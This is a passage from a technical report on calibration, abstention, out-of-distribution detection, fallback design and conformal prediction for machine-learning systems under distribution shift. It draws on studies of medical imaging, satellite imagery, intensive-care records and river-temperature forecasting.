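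Results from medical vision-language models give more reason for caution. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested four of them on chest X-rays, CT scans and retinal photographs. The researchers degraded the images, corrupted the text, or paired images with the wrong text. Performance fell sharply. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers, was only weakly related to whether the answer was right. A small additional network that used the model's internal activations was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, by up to 6 to 8 points of AUROC. It also beat a version of entropy based on agreement among sampled answers. But it needs a few hundred labelled examples to adapt to a new setting, which a team won't have for an unanticipated shift.

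The wording of a prompt can change how often a model abstains. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tested MedGemma-4B on 200 images in which the main skin lesion was covered. When asked directly for a diagnosis, the model abstained in only 12 percent of cases and usually diagnosed a common skin cancer that it could not have seen. When asked to describe the image first, it abstained in 72 percent. A team should therefore treat the prompt as part of the method and recheck calibration whenever it changes.

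Varying the prompt can also produce an ensemble with relatively little compute. Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, predicted which drugs doctors in Uganda would prescribe to children with epilepsy. Their system learned a series of prompts from 50 patients, kept the five best and averaged the resulting predictions, giving more weight to prompts that had worked better on other patients. On the half of cases where the system was most confident, its predictions matched the doctor's prescription 95 percent of the time, although this does not show whether the treatment worked. Before this adaptation, the model's errors reflected Western prescribing habits. Repeated sampling would probably not have revealed these errors, because the samples would have reflected the same habits.

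#### Figures for recent large models

Models taking Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions, also state their confidence in each answer. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) measures calibration with a root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy than ECE does. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale AI's results of 1 May 2026, and newer models have appeared since. The last column shows the error that a model with the same accuracy would have if it claimed complete certainty on every question.

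| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 | 76 |

Calibration did not improve with accuracy among the top models in the table. In August 2025, the most accurate model answered 25 percent of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 50. By May 2026, the most accurate model's accuracy was nearly twice as high, but its calibration error was 51.

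The benchmark exaggerates how overconfident models are in ordinary use, because it includes only questions that several leading models had failed. Stated confidence does carry some information, since Scale AI found that OpenAI's reasoning models reported lower average confidence on these questions than on school mathematics. One of those models, o3, was underconfident on the school mathematics. Changing the prompt also changed o3's measured calibration.

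### Comparing the options

The costs in this table are relative to one ordinary model making one prediction.

| Method | Cost | Evidence under shift | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling on ordinary data | Almost none | Good for mild corruptions, poor for strong ones (Ovadia and colleagues) | Confidence stays high as accuracy falls |
| Deep ensemble | Three to five times the computation and storage | Among the best in both large comparisons (Ovadia and colleagues; Roschewitz and colleagues) | Members share an error and agree on it |
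| Dropout or variational inference | Several runs per prediction, with up to twice the storage | Dropout usually beat temperature scaling on images; variational inference was hard to scale | Approximation misses some of the uncertainty |
| Fine-tuning a foundation model | Access to a suitable pretrained model | Better than training from scratch on real shifts | Pretraining does not suit the task |
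| Outlier data in recalibration | A small set of unrelated images | Helped single models, often harmed ensembles | Underconfidence on familiar cases |
| Token probabilities | Almost none, if the provider reveals them | Worse than agreement when the language changed (*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*) | Measures the wording as well as the fact |
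| Stated confidence | A few extra tokens | Large errors on very hard questions | Near-maximum confidence, right or wrong |
| Agreement among sampled answers | Two to ten or more answers per question | Removed a third or more of factual errors (Kalai and colleagues), but an entropy version was weak on medical images | The model repeats the same mistake |

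## Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

The estimation methods compared above reduce overconfidence under shift, but none removes it. Abstaining on the least confident cases can still help if those cases remain the most likely to be wrong after the shift. Two studies mentioned earlier, one on satellite images and one on ordinary photographs, reach opposite conclusions about whether they do.

### Does abstaining still remove errors?

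Lehmann and colleagues tested abstention on their 16 satellite-image models, each a frozen network with a small classification layer trained on top. They used four datasets with 10 to 45 classes and degraded the test images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five strengths. At each strength, they discarded the 10 percent of predictions with the lowest confidence and measured how much accuracy changed on the rest. The gain shrank towards zero as the images got worse. It fell slightly below zero for one model under cloud and for three under sensor noise, so in those cases the discarded predictions were right more often than those they kept.

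Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh were more optimistic in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They applied 18 uncertainty methods to one network design trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, then corrupted the test photographs at five strengths. AUROC, which measured how well the uncertainty scores separated wrong predictions from right ones, stayed almost constant for all but one method, while accuracy fell from about 79 percent to below 25 percent.

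Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Even with a perfect ranking, where every discarded case is an error, discarding 10 percent of cases raises a model's accuracy from a to only a/0.9. That is a gain of 9 points at 84 percent accuracy but less than 2 points at 15 percent. AUROC has no such ceiling, because it doesn't depend on how many predictions are wrong.

Lehmann and colleagues also reported a measure that does not require fixing the share of discarded cases, the area between a model's risk-coverage curve and the ideal curve for the same accuracy. A perfect ranking gives zero, and discarding cases at random gives −a ln a, where a is the model's accuracy. The table compares their results with these limits, which are approximate because they are calculated from average accuracies.

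| Images | Accuracy | Largest possible gain from discarding 10% | Excess area, measured | Excess area, random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Strongest motion blur | 47% | 5.2 points | 0.148 | 0.35 |
| Medium cloud | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Heaviest cloud | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.201 | 0.28 |

The ranking therefore got worse, from about a quarter of the random figure on clean images to about 70 percent of it under the heaviest cloud. It was still better than random, although the vanishing 10 percent gain does not show this.

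The remaining difference probably comes from the models and the data. When Mucsányi and colleagues repeated their experiment on CIFAR-10, a much smaller dataset, AUROC fell along with accuracy. They suggest that ImageNet covers so many kinds of photograph that a model trained on it handles corrupted ones better. The satellite classifiers had only 2,600 to about 25,000 training images, and their accuracy fell closer to chance. A model that is right 25 percent of the time on a thousand classes is still using a lot of information from the image. At 8 percent, the satellite accuracy under the strongest sensor noise, most predictions are guesses, and no score can rank the guesses that happen to be right above the others.

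Pretraining may matter too. In the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, corruption changed the internal features less, and confidence hardly fell as the features changed. About 14 percent of these networks' predictions were wrong and highly confident despite a large change in the image's features, compared with 6 percent for networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. Neither study separates these explanations, so a team should test the ranking on its own model.

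As the opening worked example showed, the error rate among accepted predictions can rise at a fixed threshold even when the ranking is stable. A large fall in accuracy makes the rise severe. Suppose a confidence threshold accepts 80 percent of right predictions and 20 percent of wrong ones, both before and after a shift. At 78.5 percent accuracy, it accepts 628 right and 43 wrong predictions out of 1,000, so 6 percent of the accepted predictions are wrong. At 25 percent accuracy, it accepts 200 right and 150 wrong, so 43 percent are wrong. Abstaining removes 600 of the 750 errors, but the accepted predictions are still too unreliable to act on.

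### A threshold that did not carry over

In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) saw this happen with medical images. They trained an ensemble of five networks on a public collection of 5,000 ultrasound images of thyroid nodules. The system sends an image to a radiologist if the networks disagree too much or if their average probability of cancer is intermediate. Otherwise, it recommends a biopsy or suggests that none is needed. They set the thresholds on held-out images from the same collection, then applied the system unchanged to 614 images from another collection.

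| | Original collection | External collection |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for cancer | 0.938 | 0.787 |
| ECE | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Images that pass the disagreement check | 50% (target) | 20.5% |
| Biopsy recommendations that are for cancers | 95% (target) | 76.6% |

Under the shift, far fewer images passed the disagreement check, and 84 percent of the external images went to a radiologist. But 22 of the 94 images for which the system recommended a biopsy were benign. The system suggested skipping a biopsy for only six images. All six were benign, but six is too few to show that such suggestions are safe.

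A change in prevalence explains some of the lost precision. Cancers made up 71 percent of the original images and 38 percent of the external ones. The odds correction for label shift predicts that recommendations that were 95 percent correct at the old prevalence would be about 83 percent correct at the new one. With a looser check, set to pass 80 percent of the original images, only 62 percent of 221 recommendations were correct. That is too far below 83 percent to be chance, so the images must also have differed in ways that caused the networks to make errors. For example, the two collections marked the nodules differently, which changed how the researchers cropped the images.

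### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

Since a model's confidence can stay high on unfamiliar inputs, Lehmann and colleagues suggest using other signals to decide when to abstain. An out-of-distribution detector scores how much each input differs from the training data, and the system abstains when the score exceeds a threshold. Developers often set the threshold so that 5 percent of familiar validation inputs exceed it, because this requires no unfamiliar examples.

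The detectors that need the least computation reuse the model's outputs, such as its confidence or its largest logit, and treat a low value as a sign of unfamiliarity. They would fail with the earlier length-based classifier, because these values would be higher for the 20-metre tram than for the trucks in the training data.

Distance-based detectors measure how far an input lies from known cases, usually in the network's internal features. The Mahalanobis distance compares the features φ(x) with the mean μ_c of each class, measured relative to the normal spread Σ of the features:

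$$d(x)=\min_c\sqrt{(\varphi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\varphi(x)-\mu_c)}$$

With a single feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations to the nearest class mean. If truck lengths have a mean of 8 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5, the tram is 24 standard deviations away, which is beyond any sensible threshold. Another method uses the average distance to the nearest few known cases, so the system has to store the known cases.

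Density models learn which inputs are common, without reference to the classification task. An autoencoder, for instance, learns to compress inputs like the training data and reconstruct them accurately, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the input is unusual.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, see an advantage in working directly from the inputs, because a distance between internal features cannot recover information that the classifier has already discarded. Distance-based detectors might therefore work poorly on the satellite networks whose features barely changed under corruption, though Lehmann and colleagues did not test any such detectors.

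Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the detector flags 80 percent of them along with 5 percent of the familiar ones, it raises 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how disruptive each alarm is.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as likely wrong

A familiar input can still be hard to classify. In the earlier example of a rare disease, 100 patients each had a 40 percent risk, and the model classified them all as healthy. It was wrong about 40 of them, however many similar patients were in the training data. A detector for unfamiliar inputs would correctly accept these patients as familiar, so only the model's low confidence would indicate that a doctor should review them.

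An input can also be unfamiliar but easy. If a new scanner prints its maker's logo in the corner of each X-ray, a density model may flag every image, even though a broken leg looks the same as before. Deferring all these images wastes the reviewers' time.

Experiments confirm that a score can be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs and bad at predicting errors. In Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, the Mahalanobis method was the best at telling corrupted photographs from clean ones, but it could not separate right from wrong predictions on the clean ones. The researchers had tuned it on corruptions of the same strength as those in the test, and it lost its lead when they made the corruptions one step stronger. Sadib and colleagues chose disagreement within their ensemble as a sign of unfamiliarity, but it ranked errors on the original images less well than ordinary confidence did.

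Neither signal reveals a change in diagnostic criteria, because the patients look the same and the model remains confident.

### What a detector can learn from familiar data

Developers cannot collect examples of everything a detector should catch, so they would like it to learn from familiar data alone. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) studies when this is possible. In its setting, an algorithm trains on labelled familiar data, then receives a mixture of inputs and must classify the familiar ones and mark the rest as unknown. The task is learnable if, as the training data grow, the algorithm's error approaches that of the best classifier available to it, for every distribution under consideration.

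For ordinary classification, the standard theory gives guarantees that hold whatever the distribution. Fang and colleagues proved that detection has no such guarantee. The reason is easiest to see where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Let α be the share of unfamiliar inputs in use, and let p_in and p_out be the densities of the two kinds. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the class of a familiar input is obvious, marking x as unknown is the better choice when

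$$\alpha\,p_{\text{out}}(x) > (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$$

Familiar data provide information about p_in but not about α or p_out. Two deployments could have identical training data and require opposite decisions about whether to abstain on the same x, so no amount of training data is enough to determine the right decision.

Detection is learnable only if, roughly, the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and the classifiers the algorithm can choose from are flexible enough to draw the boundary between them. The extended version of the paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), notes that some assumptions behind the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in several practical settings.

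Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find this theory too pessimistic, given that detectors often work reasonably well. They distinguish uniform learnability, in which one amount of data must suffice for every case considered, from non-uniform learnability, in which the amount may depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker definition, and the paper provides algorithms for the learnable cases. This helps less with an unanticipated shift, because a team that doesn't know which case it faces can't tell whether it has enough data. Every detector in practice relies on an assumption about how unfamiliar inputs will differ from familiar ones.

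### Obvious and subtle differences between patients

In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) tested detectors of unfamiliar inputs on two public datasets of intensive-care records: eICU, with about 55,000 patients from many hospitals, and MIMIC-IV, with about 18,000. They compared seven density models with 17 detectors added to networks trained to predict death in hospital.

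For the obvious shift, one dataset counted as familiar and the other as unfamiliar. The subtler shifts came from splitting a single dataset, for example by training on patients over 70 and treating younger ones as unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC for telling unfamiliar patients from familiar ones, where 0.5 is chance. The last three rows are detectors added to a network.

| Detector | eICU, other dataset | eICU, age | MIMIC-IV, other dataset | MIMIC-IV, first care unit | MIMIC-IV, age |
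|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Mahalanobis distance, residual network | 0.97 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Confidence, residual network | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Confidence, transformer | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The best detectors caught nearly all of the obvious cases, but none did much better than chance on age. When MIMIC-IV was the familiar dataset, the residual network was usually more confident about patients from the other dataset than about its own, so its confidence was worse than chance as a detector. The transformer did not show this reversal, but a small two-dimensional experiment showed that it too can become more confident far from its training data.

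The poor results on age may partly reflect overlap between the groups, since many younger patients have measurements that would be normal for older ones. That explanation does not apply to another test, in which the researchers multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by 10, 100 or 1,000. On eICU, the best detector reached an AUROC of 0.84 for a factor of 10 and 0.92 for a factor of 1,000. When the residual network's confidence was used instead, AUROC fell from 0.49 to 0.17 as the factor grew. Simple checks should come before any learned detector. A range check would catch a heart rate of 80,000, and a team that knows its model has seen only patients over 70 can check the patient's age directly.

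Failing to flag an unfamiliar patient does harm only if the model is wrong about that patient. *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (Azizmalayeri, 2026) reports that predictions were worse for out-of-distribution patients in two applications, comparing intensive-care units and predicting falls. Unfamiliarity is therefore informative about the risk of error, though it cannot replace an estimate of that risk.

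### Combining confidence with a detector

Systems usually combine the signals by checking the detector first. If its score exceeds the threshold, the system abstains; otherwise, it uses the model's answer and confidence. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz object that this rule rejects inputs that are slightly unusual but easy to classify. It also treats every abstention as certain, even though a score just above the threshold should count for less than one far above it.

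Their alternative, unified uncertainty calibration, treats "unfamiliar" as an additional class with its own logit:

1. Calculate the detector's score u(x) for each case in a set of familiar validation data.
2. Relabel the 5 percent of cases with the highest scores as "unfamiliar".
3. Fit a flexible function τ that turns the score into a logit, choosing the one with the lowest log loss on the relabelled data.
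4. For a new input, calculate probabilities over all the classes, including the new one.

With z_j for the logit of class j after temperature scaling, the probability that the input is unfamiliar is

$$p(\text{unfamiliar}\mid x)=\frac{e^{\tau(u(x))}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}+e^{\tau(u(x))}}$$

Suppose a camera system chooses between "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian", and the second always has a logit of 0.

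| Image | Pedestrian logit | Unfamiliarity logit | Probability of pedestrian | Probability of unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, slightly unusual | 4 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Blurred, slightly unusual | 1 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Clear, very unusual | 4 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The first two images are equally unfamiliar, but the system's probabilities favour an answer only for the clear one. A team can then apply its cost-based threshold to these probabilities. With a threshold of 0.95, even the clear image goes to the fallback.

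The danger of this flexibility is that a very confident classification can override the detector. If τ returned the distance itself, the tram would have an unfamiliarity logit of 24 and a truck logit of 28, so the system would call it a truck with 98 percent confidence. The simpler rule would have rejected it. Squaring the distance raises the unfamiliarity logit to 576, so the system rejects the tram. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz note that, for a classifier of this simple kind, the detector's score must grow faster than the logits. The familiar validation data cannot show whether it does, because they contain nothing like a tram.

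In tests on ImageNet with four detectors, the method rejected more images of unseen classes than the simple rule in nearly every comparison, by up to 7.4 percentage points. Even in that best case, it accepted about half of those images. On corrupted photographs of known classes, it changed the error rate by at most one percentage point and left calibration error at roughly 50 to 70 percent. The figures for corrupted photographs are hard to apply to a safety-critical system because the benchmark counts every abstention on them as an error, even when the model's answer would have been wrong.

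#### A fixed response to unfamiliar inputs

In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) instead use the detector as an override. Their model uses weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River, in the north-western United States, will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They assign a penalty of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert's review.

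A second model estimates the risk r(x) that the prediction is wrong, using six groups of signals that include confidence, disagreement among models and distance from the training data. The detector flags a day if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds that of 95 percent of training days. On flagged days, the system raises the estimated risk to at least one half:

$$\tilde r(x)=\begin{cases} r(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is not flagged}\\ \max\bigl(r(x),\tfrac12\bigr) & \text{if } x \text{ is flagged}\end{cases}$$

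The system sends the day to an expert if this risk, multiplied by the cost of the possible error, exceeds the cost of review. If the expert makes no mistakes, the system sends every flagged day, because the expected cost of acting is at least 0.5 × 100 = 50 for a "cool" prediction and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for a "warm" one, both more than the cost of review. But if a false alarm cost less than 2, the system could still act on a flagged "warm" prediction. A team that wants every flagged case to go to the fallback should therefore write that rule directly.

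On later years at the original site, the extra signals did not help. The second model ranked errors slightly better than confidence alone, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869, but the policy's loss was 0.567 per day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule on plain confidence. For a "cool" prediction, the policy must distinguish risks just below 1 percent from those just above it, and the second model had only 1,195 days of data to learn this from, about 8 percent of them errors.

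The override mattered when the researchers moved the system to ten other river stations, where the model was wrong on 34 to 83 percent of days. The detector flagged every day at every station, so an expert reviewed everything, at a penalty of 1 per day. This gave the lowest penalty of the tested policies at eight stations. Chow's rule deferred only 8 to 36 percent of days and never had the lowest penalty.

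This result supports having a fixed fallback, but a rule against using the model on other rivers would have achieved most of what the detector did. The detector also couldn't help choose among flagged days. When experts had time for only a fixed share of days, the system's cost was almost the same as that of Chow's rule. The comparison also depends on the expert's accuracy. With an expert who is right 95 percent of the time, the expected cost of a deferred day could be as high as 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.

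Calibrated confidence is a reasonable basis for the decision when an input is familiar, and a more complicated risk estimate should replace it only if it has been shown to reduce expected loss. When an input is far outside the training data, the detector should trigger the fallback regardless of the model's confidence.

### Choosing the fallback

When a system abstains, it doesn't use the model's answer, but someone or something must still decide how to treat the patient or control the car. The best fallback is the one with the lowest expected loss in the situation that triggered it.

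| Fallback | When it suits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | The system can reach a safe state quickly without the model | Stopping creates a new hazard |
| A simpler model | It uses other inputs, or developers tested it on a wider range of conditions | It shares the first model's gaps |
| A conservative default | One action does little harm even when it is wrong | Every action can do serious harm |
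| A person | There is enough time and information for a decision | Too many cases arrive at once |

A warehouse robot that encounters an unknown object can usually stop, because a stationary robot harms nobody and the delay matters little. It needs to be able to stop without relying on the component that failed to recognize the object.

A useful backup model relies on information the shift has not affected. If a new scanner makes X-rays look unfamiliar, a risk score based on blood tests and age may still work. Simplicity alone does not make a model safer. The length-based classifier is about as simple as a model can be, and it classified the tram as a truck with complete confidence.

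A conservative default suits cases where one possible error is much worse than another. The earlier disease example assigned a loss of 100 to a missed disease and 5 to a false alarm. Once a detector has flagged a patient as unfamiliar, the model's probability of disease is no longer reliable, so the team can instead compare the worst outcomes, which are a loss of 5 from treating the patient as possibly diseased and 100 from declaring the patient healthy. If no doctor is available, the system should therefore order the follow-up test.

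People can handle situations that no developer foresaw, but they need time to take over. A car on a motorway travels about 30 metres a second, so it covers about 150 metres if the driver takes five seconds to regain control. A system that hands control to the driver therefore needs another fallback for those five seconds, such as braking gently in the lane.

A shift also tends to trigger many fallbacks at the same time. The detector in the river study flagged every day of data from the new stations, and 84 percent of the external thyroid images went to a radiologist. If fog makes one automated taxi pull over, it will probably make the whole fleet pull over, perhaps blocking the road for ambulances. Teams should test a fallback as if every case needs it at once.

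### When abstaining is unsafe

In some situations every fallback is dangerous. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash, and a ventilator cannot switch itself off. Chow's rule still applies, with the harm done by the fallback included in the loss from deferring. If a wrong prediction has a loss of 100 and stopping has a loss of 30, the car should continue when its prediction is at least 70 percent likely to be right. If stopping is as harmful as a wrong prediction, the threshold is zero, and the car should never stop because of uncertainty alone.

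The calculation needs a probability that the shift may have made unreliable, so a team should try to keep the system out of such situations. A car can slow down or leave the motorway when its detector scores begin to rise, while it still has a hard shoulder or an exit, instead of waiting until it is in a tunnel. A ventilator can hold its last safe settings and sound an alarm. This gives staff some time but becomes dangerous if the patient's condition changes. If part of the operating domain has no acceptable fallback, the team should exclude it or provide a second system that can take over there without the model.

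## Using conformal prediction and checking its assumptions

Conformal prediction can give a doctor who takes over a case a short list of diagnoses, such as "pneumonia or heart failure", which is more useful than a message that the model was unsure. The list contains the correct answer with a probability that the developers choose, provided that new cases resemble the old ones in a specific sense. The method works with any model, even a badly calibrated one, although a poor model produces long lists.

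Researchers call the share of these prediction sets that contain the correct answer "coverage". This report uses the term "set coverage" to avoid confusion with coverage in selective prediction.

### How split conformal prediction works

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained classifier, labelled cases that played no part in training, and an error allowance α.

1. Score each held-out case by how badly its correct answer fits the model's output. A simple score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer.
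2. Sort the n scores and find the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. This score is the cutoff.
3. For a new case, score every possible answer in the same way and output all the answers whose scores are at or below the cutoff.

With 999 held-out cases and an allowance of 5 percent, the position is 0.95 × 1,000 = 950, so the cutoff is the 950th smallest score. If that score is 0.93, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.07. If the model gives an X-ray probabilities of 0.80 for pneumonia, 0.15 for heart failure and 0.05 for a healthy chest, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. With fewer than 19 held-out cases, the position would be higher than the number of scores, and the set would have to include every answer.

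When a model predicts a quantity, the score is usually the size of its error, and the set is an interval around the prediction.

### Why exchangeability gives the guarantee

Cases are exchangeable if reordering them in any way leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but patients scanned before and after a change of scanner usually are not.

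Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a short proof of the guarantee. Add the score of the new case's correct answer to the 999 old scores. If all 1,000 cases are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 positions, so it has a 95 percent chance of being among the 950 smallest. Whenever it is, it doesn't exceed the cutoff, and the set contains the correct answer. In general,

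$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

where C(X) is the set for input X and Y is the correct answer. The lower limit holds even with ties. The proof uses no property of the model.

This probability is an average over possible held-out samples as well as new cases, but a team has only one held-out sample. With 999 held-out cases, the set coverage a team actually gets has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so coverage of 94 percent would not be unusual.

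Exchangeability can fail even within one hospital. If the 999 scans come from 100 patients, scans of the same patient resemble each other more than they resemble a new patient's scan. The team should then use one scan per patient, which leaves 100 cases.

### What the average hides

Prediction sets can have 95 percent coverage overall but much lower coverage for some groups of patients. For example, coverage could be 98 percent for the 90 percent of patients with common conditions and only 68 percent for the other 10 percent.

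Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, calculate how low coverage can fall for a single class under an overall guarantee. If a class makes up a share π of cases, an overall guarantee of 1 − α ensures coverage of only 1 − α/π for that class, or zero if that number is negative. If a disease affects 5 percent of patients or fewer, prediction sets with 95 percent overall coverage could therefore leave out the disease for every patient who has it.

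Their example comes close to this limit. They studied 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years, using a model trained on a different group of patients. The system releases a patient without review if the set contains only "survives" and sends everyone else to a doctor. With an allowance of 10 percent, it initially sent every patient to a doctor. The researchers then adjusted the predicted risks to account for the death rate in the new group and recalculated the cutoff. The share of patients sent to a doctor fell to 43 percent, and overall set coverage barely changed, from 92 to 91 percent. But among the patients who died, set coverage fell from 100 to 61 percent, and the system released the other 39 percent without review. This didn't violate the guarantee, which is only 56 percent coverage for a class of this size.

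The usual remedy is to set a separate cutoff for each class, which is known as Mondrian conformal prediction. It guarantees the chosen set coverage within each class if old and new cases of that class are exchangeable. But each class needs its own labelled cases, at least 9 for an allowance of 10 percent and 19 for 5 percent. Li and colleagues calibrated on samples of 31 patients, of whom an average of about seven had died. Three quarters of the samples contained too few deaths to set a cutoff, so every prediction set based on them included death. Averaged over all samples, the system released only 2 percent of the patients who died, but it sent 96 percent of all patients to a doctor.

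### Weighting for a known covariate shift

Tibshirani and colleagues extend the method to covariate shift by using the weights from importance weighting, w(x), which give more influence to old cases that resemble new ones. Each old score gets a share of the total weight:

$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x)}$$

The new case x gets the remaining share, and the method treats its score as infinite. The shares are then added up in order from the smallest score, and the cutoff is the score at which the total reaches 1 − α. If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary conformal prediction.

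When relevant data are severely lacking, weighting produces a set that contains every answer, which is useless but does not mislead the user. In the earlier example, the only two patients over 90 among 1,000 old cases had a weight of 100 each, and the old weights add up to 1,000. A new patient over 90 also has a weight of 100, which is 100/1,100, or 9 percent, of the new total. This is more than the 5 percent error allowance, so the cutoff becomes infinite and no answer is excluded.

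The researchers tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90 percent. After an artificial covariate shift, ordinary conformal prediction sets covered the true value in an average of 82.2 percent of cases. Weighting with the true weights raised this to 90.8 percent, but results varied more between samples because fewer cases carried most of the weight. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits a similar method for label shift to Podkopaev and Ramdas.

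Outside an experiment, a team has to estimate the weights, and the guarantee holds only if those estimates are right. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the theorem also requires that new inputs occur only where old ones could have occurred. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied a classifier of pancreatic cancers to a new group of patients and found that weighting made no difference. With separate cutoffs for each class, set coverage was 84.7 percent with or without weighting, against a target of 95 percent. The best of the four methods reached 85.3 percent.

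### A limit on the loss from an unknown shift

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, ask how much set coverage a team can lose when the cases are not exchangeable. In their method, the team chooses a weight w_i between 0 and 1 for each old case before seeing the data, for example giving recent cases more weight. The loss is then at most

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,d_i}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

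Here d_i measures how much the joint distribution would change if old case i and the new case swapped places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For independent cases, d_i is at most 2δ − δ², where δ is the total variation distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

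Suppose 900 of 999 cases come from an old scanner and 99 from the new one, and the distance between the two scanners' data is 0.10. For the old scanner's cases, d_i is then at most 0.19. With equal weights, the coverage loss is at most 900 × 0.19/1,000 = 17 percentage points, so a 95 percent target guarantees 78 percent coverage. Giving the old scanner's cases a weight of 0.1 reduces the maximum loss to 9 points. Dropping them reduces it to zero, but the prediction sets' coverage then depends on only 99 cases and has a standard deviation of about 2 points.

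These weights can be chosen without knowing how the data changed, and they don't weaken the guarantee if the data are exchangeable. Barber and colleagues point out that wrong weights can spoil the 2019 method's guarantee even when there is no shift. But their own limit is informative only if the distances are small, and nobody knows the distances for an unanticipated shift. The limit also holds with distances between the scores instead of the full data, which ignores changes that don't affect the model's errors. But calculating those scores requires the correct answers for the new cases. Other methods adjust the cutoff as correct answers arrive, so they are a form of monitoring.

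### Controlling other kinds of error

In some tasks, such as outlining a tumour, the goal is to miss as little as possible rather than to produce a set that contains the correct answer. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the guarantee to any bounded loss that never rises as the output grows. The share of tumour pixels missed meets this condition because marking more pixels never increases it, but the share of marked pixels that are healthy does not, because it can rise or fall.

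The program marks every pixel whose tumour probability is at least 1 − λ. The team chooses the smallest λ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where R̂(λ) is the average loss on n labelled images and B is the largest possible loss, here 1. The second term allows for the worst possible result on the new image. If the images are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new image is then at most α. With 1,000 images of polyps in the gut and an allowance of 10 percent, the program missed an average of 9.9 percent of polyp pixels on other images from the same pool.

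#### Retinal vessels at three sites

*Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) tested this guarantee on a program that marks blood vessels in retinal photographs. It used three public collections, each taken with a different camera in a different population. After calibration at one site with a limit of 15 percent on missed vessel pixels, the program missed 27 percent at a harder site. The reported limit was still 15 percent, and nobody could have noticed the failure without labelled images from the new site.

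Recalibrating the network's probabilities doesn't help. Temperature scaling keeps the pixels in the same order, so the threshold moves with the probabilities and the program marks the same pixels as before. Importance weighting also failed, because a second classifier could tell the sites apart perfectly, which left no useful overlap for estimating weights.

Six labelled images from the new site were enough to restore the guarantee. With an allowance of 15 percent, six is the smallest number of images for which the formula above permits any misses. The program can miss an average of at most 0.8 percent of vessel pixels in those images, so it probably marks many pixels that are not vessels. More labelled images would allow a less cautious threshold.

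#### Hospitals and streets

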